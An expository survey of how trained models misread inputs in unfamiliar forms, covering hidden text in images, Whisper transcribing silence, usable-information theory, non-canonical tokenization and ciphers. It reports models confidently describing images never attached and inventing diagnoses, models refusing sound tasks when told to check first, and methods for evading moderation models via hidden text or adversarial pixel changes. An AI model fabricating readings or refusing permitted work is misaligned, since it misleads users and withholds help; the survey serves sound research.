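# How trained models misread inputs that carry information in an unfamiliar form

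## What counts as misreading an input

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs on the examples are good enough. Such models now transcribe speech, read scanned documents and screen photographs for banned material. A model misreads an input when it treats the input as having one content although the information in it supports another. This can happen even with ordinary content if it arrives in a form that the training examples did not include.

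A simple case is a profile picture altered so that its coarse areas of light and dark form a word or a web address. A person can read it by squinting or stepping back from the screen. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, collected 1,076 such pictures from a working content-moderation system. Six people transcribed them almost without error. GPT, Gemini and Claude models each answered "No text in this image" when given examples from the collection.

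### Training data and unfamiliar inputs

The distribution of a dataset is roughly the kinds of item that occur in it and how often. Training fits a model to one distribution. Good results on that distribution are evidence that the model will handle new inputs from it well, but much weaker evidence that it will handle other inputs well. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night.

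Even ordinary inputs can be missing from a training set. Developers often train small speech recognisers on transcripts produced by a larger one, OpenAI's Whisper, using recordings of people talking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) points out that such a collection contains almost no examples whose correct transcript is blank. Silence is therefore out of distribution for the resulting recognisers. A distribution also has no sharp edge. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) calls it unrealistic to expect a single threshold that perfectly separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

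### Looking inside a network

Most current models are neural networks, which process an input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the output of earlier layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier common in experiments, the last list before the answer has 2,048 entries. Researchers can record every activation, but interpreting them is harder. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, a single activation often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

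A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact about the input from a network's activations alone, without changing the network. If the probe succeeds on inputs outside its training set, the activations contain that fact in a form that a simple classifier can extract. Peng and colleagues used probes to distinguish pictures containing hidden text from matched pictures without any, using the activations of a model that could transcribe little of that text. A successful probe does not show whether the network uses the fact. To determine that, Barez and colleagues call for an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations and observes whether the output also changes.

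With a probe, the researcher must decide beforehand which fact to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such choice. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each f(x) is a non-negative number that measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the f values, which pushes most of them to zero. The dictionary has many more directions than the list it describes has numbers. *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) used a dictionary of 49,152 directions for an image model's lists of 768 numbers.

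In the narrow sense, a feature is one direction in such a dictionary. Researchers usually name it after the inputs that activate it most strongly, so a label such as "dog" is a hypothesis about what the direction represents. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats the relation between features and human concepts as an open question. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for any structure in the activations that correlates with a concept and also affects how the model responds to it. Their definition includes structures that aren't single directions but excludes any without a causal effect.

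### New form and new content

The hidden web address is a change of form, because it presents ordinary content in a new carrier. A change of content introduces something of a kind that training never covered. The technical literature mostly calls these covariate shift and semantic shift. As *ClusterMine* (2025) uses the terms, an image under covariate shift looks different from the training data but keeps its correct label, while an image under semantic shift has a correct label outside the model's label set.

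*Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) tested both sorts of change on ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each kind of picture, the last-layer activations of 100 examples were averaged into a profile, and other pictures were compared by how far their activations were from it. Microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns, match no ImageNet label. Their activations varied much more from picture to picture than those of cats, dogs or cars, and the classifiers gave the pictures many unrelated labels. Road scenes from Turkey, a familiar kind of picture under new conditions, were measurably further from a profile of Indian roads than new Indian scenes were. But standing cats were about as close to a profile of sleeping cats as other sleeping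 cats were, so a difference that is obvious to a person may barely affect the activations.

The distinction affects what one can expect of a model. A classifier with a fixed list of labels has no correct label for a rangoli, so the best it can do is signal that the picture falls outside the list. When only the form is unfamiliar, the right answer is usually one the model can give. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that, when the change of form is mild, many users would rather the model handle the input correctly than flag it.

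Some cases are hard to classify. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) tests a clear change of form, Chinese characters that have been cut up, which people still read and models do not. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) describes models that correctly read real words in photographed scenes but fail when the letters spell nothing. This case is less clear because the lettering is normal and only the string is new.

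### Five outcomes

A model given an input in an unfamiliar form may read it correctly, misread it, overlook it, or report that it cannot read it. A fifth outcome, reading meaning into noise, can occur only when the input carries no information.

Three of these appear in a single experiment by İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*. They made 300 pictures in which one phrase, drawn in thin sharp outlines, lies over another phrase in soft shading. In one picture the outlines spell SORRY ROBOT and the shading spells HAPPY HUMAN. People could read both phrases, but the six models tested almost never recovered the shaded one at full size. When the researchers shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and all six models transcribed the shaded phrase correctly in more than nine pictures out of ten, which counts as correct reading.

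Most of the models returned only the outlined phrase when asked simply to transcribe all the text in the image at 512 by 512 pixels. This is overlooking, because the response is the same as it would have been if the shading carried no information. The researchers then told the models that there were two phrases and explained how to look for the second. With these instructions, some models, especially the Gemini ones, gave a second phrase, but it was nearly always wrong. Occasionally it had a few correct letters, with likely letters filling the gaps, which is the clearest form of misreading. More often it had no connection with the shaded words. İncidelen and colleagues suspect that in those cases the model produced a second phrase because the instruction called for one, which is arguably closer to invention than to reading. Either way, whoever receives the transcript gets something other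 than HAPPY HUMAN, the phrase the picture supports.

A model is right to say that it cannot read an input when, for example, a question depends on a number in a table that is too blurred to make out. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested models on 1,600 tasks that no one could properly carry out, some because text was blurred or covered and others because of false premises or missing data, and on 200 sound tasks for comparison. Without being told to check, GPT-5 flagged 15.4% of the impossible tasks, and the best model in the test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, flagged half. When told to check first, GPT-5 flagged 84.4%. The same instruction led Gemini 3.1 Pro to refuse 79.5% of the sound tasks, though milder wording reduced this to 19.5%. Saying that an input cannot be read can therefore also be a mistake, but it at least tells the user that the model has not provided a reading.

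Whisper is the standard example of a model reading meaning into noise. Zolkepli played it 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of a space where nobody is speaking. The large-v3 version wrote words for 61.9% of them and produced some output, if only a full stop, for every one. Rates vary widely with the recordings and with what counts as output. Whisper wrote words for 97.0% of music clips, whereas an earlier study that *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites found text for 40.3% of inputs without speech. Something similar happens inside image models. Suresh and colleagues found that images of pure random noise activate features that pick out recognisable subjects in real photographs.

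To tell which outcome has occurred, one has to know what the input contained as well as what the model answered. For example, "No text in this image" is a correct reading of a plain landscape but an oversight if the landscape spells out a web address.

### Lost information and inputs built to deceive

Sometimes the input held too little information to read. In the shrunken pictures of İncidelen and colleagues, neither the models nor the human participants could read a single outlined phrase, so a model that left such a phrase out had not overlooked anything. Peng and colleagues trained a model to read hidden text, and the training helped where the letters were faint but still there. Where hiding them had largely destroyed the strokes, the trained model did no better than the untrained one, within the margin of error. Damage is often partial. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) uses identity cards,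 invoices and prescriptions with simulated blur and obstruction, and marks pixel by pixel which text is still reliable, so that a model can get credit for reporting the legible part and leaving out the rest.

Human readers are the usual check on whether information has survived. If a person can read the word, the information is in the picture, but it may still be there in a form people can't see when nobody can read it.

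Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has intentionally modified to cause an error, are a separate matter, although the boundary is not sharp. In a common method, the attacker calculates how the model's error changes with each pixel and shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error. Gupta and Passerone did this to a classifier that had been perfect on a ten-class set of clean images, and its accuracy dropped to 8.4%. People who hide web addresses in profile pictures are presumably also trying to get past a moderator, so the two cases differ in how the input is made rather than in intent. The attacker calculates the pixel changes against a particular model, or a stand-in for it, and the changes need not mean anything to a person. A hidden address is written in a form that people can read but that training neglected, and hiding it requires no knowledge of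 the model.

### Why a confident misreading is worse than an admitted failure

A confident misreading looks exactly like a correct reading, so the user has no reason to check the page or scan it again, as they would if told that the scan was illegible. Zolkepli argues that Whisper's invented sentences are worse than an error message because "nothing downstream can tell the difference". He cites a study of more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had said, and 38% of those inventions were explicitly harmful, for example because they added violence or false associations. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused longer, as people with aphasia tend to do.

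The danger is easiest to see when there is no input. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked leading models about pictures that were never attached. On average, the models described the missing pictures in over 60% of cases without mentioning that they were missing. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five types of non-existent medical images, 200 times for each type, and its answers leaned towards disease, including melanoma and heart attack. A patient whose skin photograph failed to upload could receive a cancer diagnosis and have no reason to doubt that the model had seen the picture.

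Overlooking has the same defect. The output "No text in this image" is unqualified, and a moderator who trusts it will not check the image again.

Caution can also make a model miss readable input. One Whisper variant, whose developers had added recordings without speech to its training data, produced words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips. But it also recovered just 41.1% of phrases that someone had spoken, against 69.8% for the base model, and returned nothing for 58.0% of clips of repeated speech. Its blank transcripts don't report a failure either, since a reader can't tell whether the room was silent or the model dropped a sentence. A reported failure is better for users than a misreading only if the reports are explicit and mostly occur on inputs that really are unreadable.

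Three questions follow. The first is what causes a network that has the information in its input to produce a familiar but wrong reading, or none. The second is what makes the reading wrong. In every case so far, people supplied the standard, by transcribing the picture or by knowing that the room was silent. Whether a network's internal states could be wrong by some standard of their own is a version of what philosophers call the problem of misrepresentation. The third question is how anyone could notice a misreading, from the output or from the activations, without a correct transcript.

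## Information that is present and information a model can use

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, defines exactly what it means for an input to hold the information a model needs, but the definition doesn't depend on whether the model can read it. A web address hidden in the shading of a picture can hold as much information as the same address in plain type, even if a model reads only the typed one. A newer measure, usable information, accounts for the model's abilities, but it still gives a misleading answer when a model learns from one kind of input and is then given another.

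### Entropy and mutual information

Let Y be what there is to read, such as the word in a picture, and let P(y) be the probability that the word is y. The surprisal of y is log₂(1/P(y)), in bits. An outcome with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Entropy is the average surprisal:

H(Y) = E[log₂(1/P(Y))]

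E is an average weighted by each outcome's probability, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that entropy also sets a lower limit on the average length of the code needed to send the outcomes.

Now let X be the input, here the picture. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about the word that remains for someone who has the picture. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

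I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The mutual information between a picture and a word is zero when the two are independent, and it equals H(Y), the entropy of the word, when the picture determines the word. It depends only on how often each picture occurs together with each word. Because it is an average, it doesn't assign a meaning to any single picture. The philosopher Fred Dretske's definition of information does apply to single signals. Under his definition, a signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal makes it certain.

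Processing an input cannot raise its mutual information with the source. Suppose that a word W gives rise to a picture X, and that some procedure turns X into Z without consulting W again. Then

I(Z;W) ≤ I(X;W)

If a procedure turns X into Z, anything that can be inferred from Z can also be inferred from X, because anyone who has X can run the procedure and obtain Z. This is the data-processing inequality. It holds for blurring, shrinking, scanning and passing a picture through the layers of a network, and for procedures that involve chance.

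People decrypt, translate and enlarge things to read them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) discusses messages encrypted with RSA. A computer with unlimited time could work out any such message from its encrypted version and the public key. The plain and encrypted versions therefore have the same mutual information with anything you might predict from them, such as the topic, but every real reader can predict it far better from the plain version.

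The inequality compares what an unlimited reader could infer, but re-encoding helps a limited reader by doing some of the processing that reader can't do. For example, a shrunken copy of a picture containing hidden text adds no information to the original, but when Peng and colleagues gave both to an unchanged model, its score for transcribing the text rose from 26.5 to 59.0 out of 100.

### The definition of usable information

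Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited reader with a set of permitted predictors, V, which they call a predictive family. It might contain all linear classifiers, or all settings of a particular neural network. Each predictor f in V takes an input x and assigns a probability f(y | x) to every possible answer y. When f is given no input, written ∅, the probability it assigns to y is f(y | ∅).

The score for a prediction is its log loss, −log₂ f(y | x), where y is the true answer. The loss is zero for a predictor that was certain and right, and 1 bit for one that gave the truth a probability of one half. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Three formulas then define usable information:

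Hᵥ(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y | X)]

Hᵥ(Y | ∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y | ∅)]

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y | ∅) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

Here "inf", short for infimum, is the lowest average loss that predictors in V can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The first line gives this loss for predictors that receive the input, and the second gives it for predictors that don't. The difference, Iᵥ(X → Y), is how much the input lowers this loss, in bits. When V contains every possible function, Iᵥ(X → Y) equals mutual information.

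The definition also requires V to include predictors that ignore the input. For any set of probabilities that a predictor in V can output, V must also contain a predictor that outputs those probabilities whatever the input is, and also when there is no input. Xu and colleagues call this condition optional ignorance. It guarantees that usable information is never negative, because V always contains a predictor that ignores the input and does as well as the best guess made without it.

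Processing an input can increase its usable information, so usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. Decrypting a text leaves mutual information unchanged, but it raises the information that ordinary language-processing programs can use from about zero to a substantial amount. Xu and colleagues take the same view of the features that neural networks learn. Features computed from a photograph cannot contain more information about its label than the pixels do, but they can let a much simpler classifier use that information.

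### One bit that a linear predictor cannot use

A small example shows how much the two measures can differ. Let A and B be bits set by two separate fair coin tosses, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A and B together determine Y, so the mutual information between the pair and Y is 1 bit.

Let V be the family of linear predictors, which compute a score

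s = w₁A + w₂B + c

and convert it into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that Y is 1. A score of zero means 50%, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Training can set w₁, w₂ and c to any values.

Y is 1 for the pairs (1,0) and (0,1), whose scores are w₁ + c and w₂ + c. Y is 0 for (0,0) and (1,1), whose scores are c and w₁ + w₂ + c. A good predictor would need high scores for the first two pairs and low scores for the last two. But both sets of scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so raising the total where Y is 1 raises it equally where Y is 0. Log loss also penalises a confident error more than it rewards an equally confident success. The best linear predictor therefore sets w₁, w₂ and c to zero and predicts 50% every time. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as without the input, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

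If the predictor also receives a third number, the product AB, the mutual information stays at 1 bit because A and B determine the product. But the exclusive-or equals A + B − 2AB, which is linear in the three numbers. A linear predictor with large enough weights can therefore come arbitrarily close to certainty, so the usable information is now 1 bit.

The example also shows why a failed probe may not mean that the information is absent, since many probes are linear predictors. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that activations may hold much information about a fact but encode it in such a nonlinear way that a linear predictor can use little of it.

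### The swapped lamp

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) estimates usable information by training two copies of a model, one on inputs with their labels and the other on blank inputs with the same labels. The estimate is the difference between their average log losses on held-out examples. The method assumes that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, a caveat that *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) repeats.

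This assumption fails for unfamiliar inputs, and the definition does not correct for that. The infimum selects the best predictor for whatever data the measurement uses, as if someone refitted the model to each new kind of input, but a deployed model is already fixed.

Suppose a machine is equally likely to be hot or cold, and its lamp is red when the machine is hot and blue when it is cold. From examples, a model learns to assign 99% probability to "hot" when the lamp is red and to "cold" when it is blue. Then an electrician swaps the wires, so red now means cold.

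The lamp still settles the temperature, so its mutual information with the temperature is still 1 bit. For usable information, let V contain every predictor that gives each answer at least 1% and at most 99%. After refitting, the best of them gives 99% to "cold" on red, at a loss of −log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.01 bits, and the usable information is about 0.99 bits. Neither measure has changed. The fixed model, however, now gives the true answer a probability of only 1%, and its loss is −log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.64 bits. Guessing without looking at the lamp would cost 1 bit. The model's gain over guessing is therefore

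1 − 6.64 = −5.64 bits

Usable information cannot be negative, because the family always includes a predictor that ignores the lamp, but the gain can be negative because it measures one particular model. The table adds two variations, a model that always answers 50% and a lamp whose colour is random.

| Situation | Mutual information (bits) | Usable information after refitting (bits) | Gain of the fixed model (bits) |
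|---|---|---|---|
| Wires as in training | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Wires swapped | 1 | 0.99 | −5.64 |
| Wires swapped, but the model always answers 50% | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Random colour | 0 | 0 | −2.33 |

If the input holds information, a gain near zero indicates that the model overlooks it, and a strongly negative gain indicates that the model misreads it. With the random lamp, the model reads meaning into noise. It is right half the time by luck, and its average loss is (0.01 + 6.64)/2 ≈ 3.33 bits. The gain is negative in this case too, so telling noise from a misread signal requires the mutual information as well as the gain.

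The size of a negative gain reflects confidence as well as error. A model that gave only 60% to the wrong temperature would have a gain of −0.32 bits, and one that gave it 100% would have an infinite loss. Averages can also mislead. If an electrician had swapped the wires on about 15% of a large number of machines, the model's average gain would be close to zero, even though it used every lamp and misread only the swapped ones.

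It is therefore better to examine inputs one at a time. Ethayarajh and colleagues define a score for a single input x with true label y, called pointwise V-information:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′(y | x) − log₂ g(y | ∅)

Here g′ is the model trained with inputs and g is the model trained on blanks. A negative score means that the model would have done better on this example by ignoring the input. One dataset consists of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. "Wash you!", labelled ungrammatical, scored −4.6 bits for the language model BERT, which means that BERT gave that label about one twenty-fifth of the probability it gave without seeing the sentence. Some of the lowest-scoring sentences turned out to be mislabelled, so a strongly negative score is evidence of a misreading only if the label is correct.

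### Where the information goes unused

A wrong or empty answer can arise at several points between the source and the output. In *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation*, Wang and Dai (2026) prove that a model's loss exceeds the minimum achievable from the source by the sum of three non-negative gaps. The communication gap comes from information lost before the input reaches the model. The family gap comes from information that the input holds but no predictor in the model's family can use. The deployment gap is how much worse the actual model performs than the best predictor in its family.

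In one example, three receivers must each report B, the second of two random bits, A and B. The first receiver gets only A. The second gets both bits, but its permitted predictors can use only A. The third gets both bits and has predictors that could use them, but the deployed predictor always gives B a 50% chance of being 1. Each receiver loses exactly 1 bit, but the first needs a better connection, the second needs a richer family of predictors, and the third needs better training or calibration.

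On the swapped lamp, the communication gap is zero, the family gap is about 0.01 bits and the deployment gap is about 6.63 bits. Wang and Dai's receivers all end up guessing, so none can lose more than the 1 bit of available information. A model that misreads the input can lose more than that, because it does worse than it would have done without the input.

Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, compares a similar pair of systems to distinguish storing information from using it. Both store the same bit, so the same predictors could recover it equally well from either one. One system uses the bit to answer and is never wrong, while the other answers as if the bit were always 0 and is wrong half the time. Wu warns that usable information is "not the performance of the deployed controller". The failure would be more serious if two inputs that need different answers left a system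 in the same state, because no later procedure could answer both correctly.

The model's output may still contain the information. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) divides expected loss into several parts. Two of these parts are miscalibration, where the stated probabilities don't match the actual frequencies, and information loss, where the output no longer distinguishes cases that the input distinguishes. The swapped-lamp model's loss of 6.64 bits is all miscalibration. It still gives different answers for red and blue, so anyone who knew about the wiring could reverse its answers and be right every time. The 1-bit loss of the model that always answers 50% is all information loss, so no correction of its output would recover the temperature. Actual misreadings can combine the two. A transcriber that turned many unfamiliar words into the same familiar one would be wrong and would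 also erase the differences between them.

### Observers with limited computation

Usable information requires someone to choose a family of predictors and a question for them to answer. Finzi and colleagues ask instead how much of a dataset an observer with limited computing time could learn, whatever the question. Among all programs P that can compute the probability of the data X within a time limit, they select the one that minimises

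|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of the selected program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that the observer can extract. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that still looks random.

Researchers tested the idea by training language models to predict cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of cells, each on or off, and at every step a fixed rule set each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They learned quickly under rule 15 and made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54 they improved slowly for as long as they trained, and the measured epiplexity was high. The starting row determines the result under all three rules, so by Shannon's measure no uncertainty remains once that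 row is known.

Among unfamiliar forms that no current model can read, this work distinguishes those that more training would help with from those that would look like noise to any program with a realistic amount of time. But epiplexity, like usable information, is defined by the best program for the data at hand, so it can't show when an already trained model is confidently wrong. Finzi and colleagues also say that it doesn't guarantee good performance on out-of-distribution tasks.

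*Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026) studies a case closer to that of a deployed model, in which a language model receives speech or images through an encoder, a separate network that turns the sound or picture into activations. Communications engineers call a receiver mismatched if it is designed for one kind of signal but has to decode another. Billa applies the term to a language model that learned mostly from text and has to interpret activations from speech. Billa compares how much information the activations contain about some attribute with the generalised mutual information, which is the most that the model's fixed way of scoring answers can extract.

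The speech model Ultravox contained much more information about emotion than it used. A linear probe on the language model's last layer identified which of six emotions a speaker was expressing 55.7% of the time, while Ultravox itself chose correctly only 17.3% of the time, about the same as random guessing. Billa then trained the language model on emotion labels without changing the encoder. Ultravox's accuracy rose to 61.8%, but the probe's rose only to 63.2%, so most of the usable evidence was evidently present before the extra training.

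A fixed model can improve when part of its input is removed, although this never helps the best predictor in a family that can ignore its input. Billa removed the directions in an image model's activations along which ordinary text varies little. These directions made up 71% of the variation, but removing them lowered the model's loss by 11.1%. Removing the same number of random directions also lowered the loss, by 5.1%, so part of the benefit may not depend on whether a direction is familiar from text.

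Even Billa's measure doesn't separate overlooking from misreading. Generalised mutual information is a rate of successful communication, which cannot be negative, so it is zero both for the swapped-lamp model and for one that ignores the lamp. Ultravox's 17.3% accuracy is also ambiguous, because the model could have been undecided or confident in the wrong emotion. Billa cites a separate benchmark, LISTEN, on which speech models inferred emotion from a speaker's words rather than from the tone of voice. This suggests misreading, at least when words and tone conflict, but settling the question would require the probabilities Ultravox gave to all six emotions.

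## Text in unusual tokens, spellings and codes

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The same string can be cut in many ways, but training uses only one. A different cut gives the model the same information in an unfamiliar form, because joining the tokens still restores every letter.

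### How text becomes tokens

Most current models use byte-pair encoding. The vocabulary begins with single bytes, the units in which computers store characters. A program finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this many times. To tokenize a new string, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and makes the same joins in the same order, so a given string always gets the same tokenization, called the canonical tokenization.

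The same string can be split into tokens from the same vocabulary in different ways. For example, "cat" can be one token, "c" followed by "at", or three single letters. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Broken Tokens?*). An alternative tokenization is a cleaner test than a typing error of whether a model can read familiar content in an unfamiliar form, because a typing error changes the string as well as the tokens.

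### Twenty benchmarks in unfamiliar tokens

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training on requests paired with good responses. They used 20 benchmarks, 11 with multiple-choice answers and nine with written ones. They split the canonical tokens into smaller ones at random in one condition and made every character its own token in the other. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

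| Model | Random tokenization | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The scores are surprisingly high, given that none of these models had seen such sequences in training. They somewhat overstate how well the models read the sequences, though, because a model can keep part of its score by guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, most with four answer choices, OLMo-2 fell from 85.4% to 36.4% with one token per character, and guessing would earn about 25%. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Qwen-2.5 lost nothing on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, but fell from 72.4% to 45.8% on Winograd, where it had to work out what a pronoun refers to.

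Splitting text into smaller tokens generally reduced performance more, and models with better normal scores lost less. Performance also dropped less on written answers than on multiple-choice ones. The models wrote their answers in canonical tokens even when the question was in unusual ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this helped because longer answers gave the model more familiar text to work from.

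### The right word with the wrong spelling

Two further tests examined how Llama-3.1-8B reads a single word in unusual tokens. In the first, the model had to repeat the word while correcting any typing errors. The base version, which has only learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, gave the right word 90.8% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 92.0% of the time. In the second, the model saw a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens next to a real misspelling of it in its usual tokens, and had to pick out the misspelling. The base version was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

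The models could therefore identify the word but not judge whether it was spelled correctly. This would hardly matter in translation, but a model used for proofreading might mark correct words as errors.

Scores near 50% show only that the models couldn't tell the two cases apart. Zheng and colleagues go further and conclude that the models treat unusual tokens as misspellings, which the output of base models supports. When the researchers gave base models questions with one token per character, the replies were close to gibberish. For example, someone who liked to entertain wanted a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread, and the reply was on topic but terribly spelled, with phrases like "haviin gauests at your hoome". At most 32% of the words in such replies were among the 10,000 most common in English.

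A base model continues a text in the style it began in, so it will most likely continue a badly misspelled text with more bad spelling. Instruction tuning teaches a model to reply fluently however the request is written. To find out which part of that training matters, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the small base model Llama-3.2-1B in several ways. After ordinary instruction tuning, 78.6% of the words in its replies were on a list of common words. This fell to 7.0% when the training data ran each request and response together without marking the boundary, and to 18.1% when markers separated two halves of a single passage. The model evidently has to learn that the request and the response are separate texts that need not share a style.

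The two versions of Llama-3.1-8B had similar scores on both word tests, so instruction tuning seems to change how the model uses what it reads more than how well it reads. A fluent reply is therefore poor evidence that a model has read the form of its input correctly.

### When unfamiliar tokens help

The tokenizer for Llama 3.1 splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. People group digits from the right, as in 8,492,079,913, so that the groups stand for billions, millions, thousands and units. When Zheng and colleagues regrouped the digits from the right, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% without further training.

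Single-character tokens raised the model's accuracy on other tasks, from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of computer code and from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting how often a letter occurs in a word. The researchers chose these tasks because they seemed to depend on the details of the string, so the gains don't contradict the losses on ordinary questions. The gains show that a model doesn't always work best with the form it was trained on. Both ways of grouping the digits carry the same information, but one is easier for the model to use.

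### Languages other than English

English has a large share of most tokenizers' vocabularies, and the tolerance that Zheng and colleagues found is much weaker in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests in 27 languages on six benchmarks. With random tokenization, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7% of its average score, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. With one token per character, the losses were 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%. In the English tests, which used different benchmarks, the same Llama model lost about 12% with random tokenization and about 21% with one token per character.

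Models were generally more sensitive to non-canonical tokenization in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. The exception is when the canonical tokenization leaves almost nothing to cut. Qwen's tokenizer, for example, comes close to giving each Bengali character its own token, so a typical Bengali sentence has only a few thousand possible tokenizations, compared with roughly 10⁶⁴ under Gemma's. On a set of science questions in Bengali, single-character tokens reduced Gemma's accuracy from 65.6% to 47.0% but Qwen's only from 57.7% to 53.0%.

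Unusual tokenizations are usually longer than canonical ones, and length alone could make a text harder to process. To limit this effect, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions with tokenizations at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy fell only from 88.0% to 87.9% in English, but from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian. Where the text is split evidently matters in some languages even when the length hardly changes. However, most losses in this test were only a few percentage points, and splitting the text into smaller pieces reduced accuracy more.

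Unusual tokens can also distort the content a model extracts. In another experiment, Ghosh and Jyothi recorded a model's final activations for a sentence and looked for the sentence in another language with the most similar activations, which should be the translation if the activations represent meaning well. This search found fewer translations for all three models when the text was in unusual tokens. This suggests that, in languages other than English, models misread some of the content as well as the spelling.

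Evidence is mixed on whether training on several tokenizations of the same text helps. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English questions, each repeated 30 times in tokenizations that ranged from canonical to single characters. Average accuracy across languages rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly tokenized questions and from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonically tokenized ones. The relative loss from random tokenization was 8.5% before the training and 8.6% after it. Ghosh and Jyothi call the method an effective mitigation, but it seems to have made the model better at the questions without making it much less sensitive to how they were tokenized.

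### Ciphers and the pull of probable text

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". People in online forums often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. Anyone who knows the shift can decode a message mechanically, without any idea of its likely content.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sentences in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and told them the shift. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly for a shift of 1, 76% for a shift of 3 and about half for a shift of 13 (rot-13), but less than 3% for every other shift. Those three shifts were also the three most common in a large sample of web text. A lack of spelling knowledge can't explain the failures, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of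 single-token words correctly in a separate test.

Accuracy also depended on how probable the correct answer was. The researchers took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the word order to make the sentences even less probable. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences from rot-13 but only 13% of the shuffled ones, although the decoding procedure is the same for both.

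McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(text | code) ∝ P(code | text) × P(text)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate text fits the code. The second, the prior, is how probable the text is before anyone looks at the code. The prior makes no difference for a perfect decoder, because only one text fits. If the decoding is uncertain, several texts fit to some degree, and the prior affects which one is chosen.

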